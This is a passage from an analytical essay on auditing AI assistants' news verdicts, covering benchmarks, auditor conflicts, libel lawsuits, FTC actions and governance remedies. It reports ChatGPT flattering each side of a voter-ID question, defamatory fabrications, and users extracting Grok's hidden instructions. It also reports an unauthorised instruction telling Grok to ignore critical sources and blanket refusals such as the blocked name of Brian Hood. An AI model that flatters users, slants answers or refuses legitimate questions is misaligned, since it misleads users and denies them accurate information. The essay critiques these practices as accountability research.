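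The same arithmetic magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true claims would fail about 16 per cent of flawless answers with 17 claims. Wilde and colleagues found that their AI judge tended to reject too many claims. They say roughly 85 per cent of its "false" labels were correct or defensible, but the defensible ones include ambiguous claims, which human experts were supposed to mark as true under the company's own standard. The published error rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

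The 90 per cent figure depends even more on the other two checks. Nearly 36 per cent of election answers contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), so at least 54 per cent must have failed without one. Some of those failures matter, such as ChatGPT agreeing with each framing in turn when asked whether voter ID laws protect democracy and then whether they threaten it. It matters less that Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has, because an odd source doesn't make the answer wrong.

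NewsBench also gives each answer a separate source score from 0 to 100. The AI judge sorts every cited source into one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags state-controlled outlets, and a fixed formula turns these labels into the score. Answers without sources get no score. The formula doesn't yet penalise fabricated sources, so an invented government document could raise an assistant's score. A high score also doesn't mean that the facts are right. Claude had the best average source score, 81.5, and ChatGPT came third with 74.3 despite making far fewer errors.

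### Three audits of election answers

Two other 2026 audits of election answers reached much lower totals. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for ISD, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six assistants how to vote in ten US states. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, asked seven assistants similar questions for a non-profit, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

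| Audit | What counted as a failure | Failed | Could mislead a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | False claim, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% | not reported |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% | 12% |
| Dewey Square Group | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% | 5.9% |

A voter who needs a registration deadline should care most about the last column.

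The audits agree much more closely on how the models compare. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time in the ISD study and avoided factual errors 91 per cent of the time in NewsBench. Gemini came second in both, with Claude and Grok well behind. The Dewey Square Group found errors in one in ten ChatGPT answers and one in three Claude answers. The audits didn't all test the same model versions, and OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the Dewey Square findings. Still, three teams using different questions and graders found a similar gap between ChatGPT and Claude, and that agreement is better evidence than any one audit's overall figures.

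The ISD study also shows that a single total can hide differences between languages and between types of question. In English, 71 per cent of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 per cent in Spanish. But when asked leading questions in English based on false or misleading claims about elections, no model endorsed the claim more than 4 per cent of the time. An assistant can be good at rejecting a conspiracy theory about voting machines and still omit the deadline for a postal ballot.

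### Who audits the auditors?

Almost everyone with the skill to audit an assistant has some interest in the result. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites and an assistant that uses them. Public broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and fact-checkers lose readers to AI summaries. Full Fact develops its own AI tools.

Forum AI has the most complicated conflicts of interest. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that Perplexity's venture fund invested in the company's $3 million first round. Perplexity competes with all four assistants in NewsBench and was not tested itself. Some of Forum AI's experts are paid and others own shares. A profile of the company, *Targeting High-Stakes Domains Requiring Expert Oversight*, lists training data and licensed news packs among its products, which a developer might buy to improve a model that scores badly.

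None of this shows that Forum AI altered a result, and Perplexity would hardly have wanted ChatGPT to score well for accuracy. But outsiders can't fully check the neutrality results, because Forum AI keeps its complete decision rules secret. The IFCN's rules suggest that any auditor should at least name its large funders, disclose what it sells to the companies it tests, publish its method and corrections, and accept complaints. Dividing the work also helps. In the test of foreign propaganda that Huo describes, NewsGuard helped write the questions and supplied the fact checks, while NPR analysed the answers.

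Labels for news outlets need the same scrutiny. NewsBench treats Al Jazeera as state-controlled but the BBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle as editorially independent, despite their public funding. Al Jazeera's funding from Qatar is a good reason for caution about stories involving Qatar, but a poor reason to mark down an answer about a strike in Gaza if Al Jazeera had a reporter there and others didn't. Experts agreed less about this label on new examples than on those used to develop the rules (0.69 against 0.93). When a label is contested, an auditor can publish the results with and without it.

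Companies have reasonable complaints too. Anthropic asked to see the data behind Forum AI's report, and a company can't fix or dispute an error it hasn't seen. But a company that gets the questions in advance can address only those, as Google did when it removed AI Overviews for certain phrases about liver tests. Full Fact's published questions carry this risk, and NewsBench reduces it by adding about 500 new prompts a month.

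An auditor can keep some questions secret until it has marked the answers, then publish them and write new ones. It can also compare an assistant's scores on the two sets. An assistant that scores 95 per cent on the published questions and 80 per cent on equally hard new ones has probably been tuned to the published ones.

### What access does an auditor need?

According to Full Fact, the chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there was broad agreement on independent auditors with access to companies' systems. For contested events, the most important access is to the product people use. NewsBench and most of the ISD study used developer interfaces, which may lack a consumer app's instructions and safeguards. NewsBench also ran every model at a high reasoning setting and told it to admit uncertainty, so its scores may overstate how well the assistants available to ordinary users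 perform. Meta offered no comparable interface, so ISD's researchers had to type each question into Meta AI by hand.

Companies could give approved auditors an automated way to question the consumer version of an assistant, using a fresh account and a chosen location. The companies should not be able to tell which questions come from auditors, since they could then give those questions more computing power. Auditors could check for this by also running some tests from ordinary accounts.

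Each answer should come with a record of the exact model version, the assistant's searches, the pages it retrieved and whether it opened any attached video. An auditor could then tell a failed search from a misreading of a good source. NewsGuard warns that people who repeat its audit weeks later will probably get different results. A saved answer with a version number lets them check how the answer was graded even if they can't reproduce it.

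Auditors also need notice of changes. A company may alter the model, its instructions, its search index or the rules for when to search, and any of these can change a verdict. The company should record each change and its date in a public log, and keep the previous version available to auditors for a few months. Auditors could then run the same questions on both versions and see whether an update had made the assistant worse at handling Hindi or video, for example. The company should also keep the old search results, because a new article can improve an answer without any change to the model.

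An audit needs enough questions to detect such a change. Suppose an update cuts accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. In a test of 30 separate questions, expected errors rise from three to six, but an unchanged assistant would make six or more errors about one time in 14. With 600 questions, expected errors rise from 60 to 120, and an unchanged assistant would almost never make that many. For breaking news, the questions must also cover many events, because 600 questions about one explosion mostly measure how well the assistant handled that explosion.

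## Who answers for a wrong verdict, and who controls the answer?

An audit can show that an assistant gave wrong verdicts, but the auditor can't make the company correct them, pay compensation or hand over its records. Courts, press councils and ombudsmen have some of these powers over newspapers, though their powers are often weaker than readers suppose. Users also need to know who can change an assistant's answers, because that person may have a stake in the verdict.

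### How newspapers answer for errors

A newspaper's editor decides what it prints and answers for it. Swedish law requires every newspaper to name a responsible editor, who is legally liable for its contents even without having read them.

*FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism, divides editorial authority into three parts: the right to decide what appears, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026). A newspaper editor has all three. With an AI assistant, engineers decide how it answers, the newspapers it cites lend it credibility, and the company tells users in small print to check the answers themselves.

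Readers who get nowhere with an editor have three other places to go.

| Where to complain | Who can use it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| A court, for defamation | The person or company that the false statement is about | Internal documents, testimony and damages |
| A press council | People the story affects, and sometimes any reader | A published correction or ruling, from newspapers that have joined |
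| An ombudsman | Any reader | Usually nothing, though the ombudsman can publish criticism |

Press councils depend on newspapers' consent. The New York Times refused to cooperate with the National News Council, which examined complaints against American national media from 1973 until it closed in 1984. Britain's largest press regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), has more power because its members sign a contract. It can order a correction, decide how prominent it must be, and impose fines of up to £1 million, though it fined nobody in its first ten years. Joining is voluntary, and the Guardian and the Financial Times never did.

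An ombudsman, also called a public editor or readers' editor, takes complaints, questions the staff and publishes a judgement. The Courier-Journal in Louisville, Kentucky, appointed the first at an American newspaper in 1967. The New York Times created its post in 2003, after its reporter Jayson Blair fabricated and plagiarised stories.

The Washington Post dropped its ombudsman in 2013, and the New York Times did the same in 2017. The Times's publisher argued that readers on social media had become a more vigilant watchdog than one person could be. Newspapers were also cutting staff, and an in-house critic was an easy position to cut. Online critics find many errors, but an editor can ignore them more easily than a colleague whose job is to ask for an explanation and print the reply.

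### What courts have decided about AI answers

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Section 230, a US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't cover statements an AI system generates.

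Such lawsuits are still rare. In June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counted the eighth and ninth in American courts. The table lists the best-known American cases, a German one and a European data-protection complaint.

| Case | Statement at issue | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host faced an accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
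| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | An author was serving a life sentence for murder | Judge let part proceed in September 2026; Keene amended his complaint in October |
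| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran fraudulent schemes | Google lost in June 2026 and said it would appeal |
| noyb complaint against OpenAI | A Norwegian man had murdered two of his children | Filed in March 2025; no published decision appears to have followed |

Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had given the false accusation to only one journalist, who didn't believe it, and because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong. Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up, but the Georgia court found no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

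Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger argument because he complained first. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the ruling that let his case proceed, describes letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced between 14 August and 17 October. A refusal to correct a known error can be evidence of actual malice. The knowledge must be Google's, not the AI's (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), so Starbuck will have to show that the people responsible for the answers knew of the problem.

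Starbuck could still lose, because at this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether a claim is possible and must give the claimant the benefit of the doubt. Adams even accepted, for now, the AI's statement that it had given falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the AI unreliable while relying on its output. The figure may well be invented, but if the case continues, Starbuck can demand Google's internal records. A court can therefore force a company to disclose facts it would otherwise leave out of a public error log.

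James Keene also says he complained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 for an "unknown error" but kept publishing false statements about him until late September 2026.

Unlike most of the others, Wolf River Electric has evidence of lost sales. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the AI Overview. The company estimates its losses at $110 million to $210 million. It also appears not to be a public figure, so it probably won't have to prove actual malice. The January ruling settled only which court will hear the case.

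Courts disagree about how far a warning protects the provider. *Google* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in Keene's case, Google argued that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts. In Munich, it argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this argument, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). They held that Google had made new statements of its own, because the overview evaluated the search results and put them in its own words. PPC Land reports that a search on 10 February, after the publishers had sent a legal warning, still produced a similar answer.

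The warning may be a good legal defence, but it undermines a verification service. Users have little reason to ask an assistant whether a bombing happened if its maker has persuaded a court that no reasonable person would take its answers as fact.

European data-protection law offers another route, because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections without proving malice or lost income. The Austrian privacy group noyb used it on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer in an answer that included true details about his family and home town. In an earlier complaint, from April 2024, noyb said that OpenAI had been unable to correct a public figure's date of birth. Regulators can impose large fines if they uphold these complaints, but the law covers only answers about an identifiable person.

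### When a false report has no claimant

According to Adams, a defamation suit requires a statement that refers to the person suing. Grok's claim that the footage from Minab came from Peshawar referred to nobody who could sue. It misled users about the deaths of schoolchildren but damaged no living person's reputation. ChatGPT's statement that US forces had not captured Maduro didn't defame anyone either. An assistant that blames the wrong army for a strike is almost as safe from being sued, since American governments can't sue for libel.

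A false report about a public event reaches court only if it also harms someone identifiable. In 2023, Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over false claims about the 2020 US election. Dominion, a maker of voting machines, could sue because the claims named it, but the millions of voters who heard them had no grounds to sue.

One way to fill this gap is to adopt a rule like IPSO's, which lets any reader complain about a significant inaccuracy, even in a story about somebody else. No comparable body takes complaints about assistants' verdicts.

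A government regulator can also act without an injured claimant. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the FTC asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. That list does not include the accuracy of answers, but the FTC could use the marketing materials it requested to examine accuracy if a company has advertised its assistant as more reliable than it is.

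The FTC addressed accuracy more directly in a policy statement it proposed on 1 July. Arnold & Porter (2026) explain that the agency would consider it deceptive for a company to distort its system's answers to serve undisclosed aims, including ideological ones. Reed Smith quote the agency's view that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for "truthful and accurate outputs". A company could reduce its liability by disclosing the distortion, but Inside Privacy notes that a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

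This would cover hidden manipulation but not an honest mistake about a video. It would also let the FTC decide which answers are distorted. The FTC's chair co-chairs President Trump's task force on AI, and Trump was a party to the dispute over who hit the school in Minab. An independent regulator would be better placed to judge an answer about that dispute.

The proposal is also meant to override some state laws on AI. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency had no authority to override those laws and had not shown that obeying them deceives anyone.

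### Who can change Grok's answers

A developer can steer an assistant without retraining it. Before each conversation, the developer gives the model written instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Changing a sentence in them takes minutes and can affect every later answer.

In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its instructions, including one to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. If the instruction had still been in place in March 2026, Grok might have had to ignore PolitiFact's article contrasting Trump's claim about Minab with the evidence of a Tomahawk missile.

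In May 2025 Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about other things. DW reported that one user had asked about the television company HBO. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent staff from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

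Publishing the instructions let outsiders see some later changes. In July 2025, they could read a new line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support. Grok posted antisemitic messages within days, and xAI removed the line. Publication made it easier to find a possible cause but didn't prevent the messages.

Instructions also explain only part of an assistant's behaviour. That same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians, though the instructions users had extracted didn't tell it to. xAI then added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

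Nobody outside xAI can confirm who made the first two changes or why. But one person was apparently able to alter the answers of a service that millions of people use to check the news. The fact-checker Tommaso Canetta told DW that there was a clear danger of political control over what Grok learns from, given its owner's support for Trump.

### When a government sets the limits

Chinese developers work under rules that require AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The August 2026 audit by Lin and Blachez compared how Chinese and Western assistants handled false pro-China claims. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that the audit used ten claims and gives the share of questions each group declined to answer. The last two rows are derived from the published figures.

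| | Chinese assistants | Western assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to debunk the claim | 53% | 24% |
| Declined to answer | 24% | 0.5% |
| Failed in another way | 29% | 23.5% |
| Failures among questions they answered | 38% | 24% |

Refusals account for about four-fifths of the gap. But the Chinese assistants also failed more often when they did answer, on 38 per cent of questions compared with 24 per cent for the Western ones. For example, DeepSeek said China had blockaded four major Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025, a claim NewsGuard identifies as false. A shipping company that relied on this answer might have cancelled a voyage unnecessarily.

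The test covers only ten claims, all false and all favourable to one government, so it can't show whether the Western assistants are equally open about Western governments. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) found that five Chinese models failed 60 per cent of the time, but the lower figure in 2026 may reflect different claims and models rather than progress.

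Someone who gets a confident false answer can't tell whether it came from a rule, the training data or a bad search. Western assistants can also pass on a government's version of events. They repeated more pro-China falsehoods in Mandarin than in English.

### Verdicts about the company itself

In the autumn of 2026, when people asked ChatGPT or Claude about the incidents the FTC was investigating, they were asking a product about its own maker. The company knew more about the events than most journalists did and had more to lose from a damaging verdict.

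Investors and customers create weaker conflicts of interest. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. If Qatar's funding is a reason for caution about Al Jazeera's coverage of Qatar, it is some reason for caution about these companies' assistants too, though a minority investor has much less influence than an owner. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the US military was later a party to the dispute over Minab. None of this shows that a company changed an answer to please an investor or a customer.

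People who sue a company can also gain influence over it. Starbuck had a real complaint against Meta, whose AI assistant had falsely linked him to the attack on the Capitol. When Meta settled with him, it took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, but others with different politics didn't get the same access.

Newsrooms have the same problem, and silence is a common but poor solution. When Michael Bloomberg ran for president in 2019, Bloomberg News announced that it would not investigate him or, for the sake of fairness, his Democratic rivals. An assistant that refused every question about its owner would also be even-handed but unhelpful.

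A better answer would disclose the connection in its first lines, give the verdict and link to reporting by organisations the company doesn't own or pay. Auditors can check for favouritism by asking the same question about the owner and a rival. If Grok applied a stricter standard of evidence to accusations against Musk than to those against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, auditors could probably detect the difference with a few hundred such pairs of questions. They can choose the pairs using ownership disclosures, which the fact-checkers' code requires.

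### Rules, logs, editors and ombudsmen

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave and tells them not to steer users towards an agenda of their own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else. It allows Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause the company, but otherwise gives Anthropic's interests no special weight in what Claude tells people. These instructions could conflict if a user asked about a scandal at Anthropic, because an honest verdict might harm the company.

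Published rules let outsiders say exactly how an answer went wrong. If ChatGPT pushes an agenda, for example, a user can point to the rule it broke. But a model might not follow its rules, and a company could add private instructions that contradict them. The FTC proposal would make it riskier to hide such instructions.

A log of changes to private instructions would help if it covered every change that affects verdicts. Each entry should record the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and who requested and approved it. Requiring two people to approve changes would probably have stopped the February 2025 instruction if a single employee added it. This rule would not stop an owner who can dismiss both approvers.

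A separate editorial unit would set the rules for sources and verdicts, and the company's owner, sales department and government relations team could not overrule it. Reuters has some legal protection of this kind. A separate company holds a special share in its parent, Thomson Reuters, and can use it to stop an unapproved buyer from taking control. An AI company could similarly let independent trustees control the unit's budget and appointments.

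The head of the unit would be the closest equivalent to a named editor, but the title would mean little without control over the assistant. Yu, Chi and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) and concluded that journalists remain formally responsible for outcomes shaped by AI decisions they can't fully see or control. European law already gives weight to formal responsibility by exempting publishers from labelling AI-generated text on matters of public interest if someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. Nobody can read every answer an assistant gives, so its editor would need the power to inspect the logs, change the instructions and suspend a feature.

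An outside ombudsman could hear complaints from anyone, including about events with no claimant. The nearest precedent at a technology company is Meta's Oversight Board, which began accepting cases in October 2020 and issued its first decisions in January 2021. Meta pays for it through a trust, and has agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts but not its advice on general policy. A company can still keep its largest decisions away from an oversight body it creates. In January 2025 Meta announced changes that included ending fact-checking in the United States, and in April the board criticised it for announcing them hastily and outside its regular procedure.

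| Remedy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Outsiders can compare answers with a stated standard | The model or the company may not follow them |
| Log of changes | Shows who altered the instructions, and when | Explains little about behaviour that comes from training |
| Separate editorial unit | Can refuse an improper order before it takes effect | Depends on a budget the owner can't cut |
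| Outside ombudsman | Hears complaints about any false report | Usually acts after the harm, and may lack power to compel |

The editorial unit would best protect verdicts from an owner's interference, while the ombudsman would give users the best way to challenge them. Both would need the rules and the log to do their work. No major provider appears to have given either one independent power over its assistant's verdicts on news.

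### Does liability buy care or silence?

The best argument for liability is that complaints alone don't seem to be enough. Google received complaints from Starbuck, Keene and the Munich publishers, and by their accounts false statements continued. A company that might have to pay damages has a reason to read complaints, correct the answer and test whether the correction works. Liability also makes the company that profits from the product compensate the people its errors harm, such as a man whose neighbours think he is a murderer.

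Liability can also make companies avoid a subject. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT wrongly described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. He later dropped the matter. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer before writing his name. The block prevented the libel, but it also kept ChatGPT from naming him as someone who had helped to expose the scandal. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that the Munich ruling will similarly lead AI search tools to stop naming businesses whose identity is ambiguous.

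The rule for when to answer helps to show where this caution would fall. Suppose an answer earns the company B, and a wrong one costs it L on average in legal claims. If the company follows only its own interests, it will answer when the probability p that the verdict is right satisfies

p > L / (B + L).

Suppose a 90 per cent threshold serves users best for two questions: who planted a bomb, and where someone filmed a video. Let L be 99 times B for the first question, because naming the wrong bomber could bring a lawsuit, and zero for the second, because placing the video in the wrong country would not.

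| Question | Best threshold for users | Company's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who planted the bomb? | 90% | 99% |
| Where was the video filmed? | 90% | 0% |

The company would be too cautious about the bomber and careless about the video. Its reputation gives it some reason to get the video right, so the real threshold is above zero, but defamation law adds no further reason. Raising damages would only make the company more cautious about the bomber, without making it more careful about the video.

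Lawmakers could narrow it by protecting companies from liability for an answer that accurately attributes an accusation to a named source, says it is unproven and includes the accused person's denial. A company would lose that protection if it ignored a well-supported complaint. The attribution must be accurate because, in the two lawsuits Volokh counted in June 2026, the claimants say that AI summaries overstated allegations in published documents.

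But people can also use complaints to suppress accurate answers. A minister who wants to hide a massacre could send a legal notice about every answer that mentions it, and deleting them all would be the company's cheapest response. The law should therefore require complaints to include evidence, and let the company change a verdict to "not yet established" instead of removing the subject.

Even then, nobody could sue because an assistant had stayed silent about a real attack. An ombudsman who accepted complaints about refusals as well as errors would give the company at least one reason to have the assistant answer.
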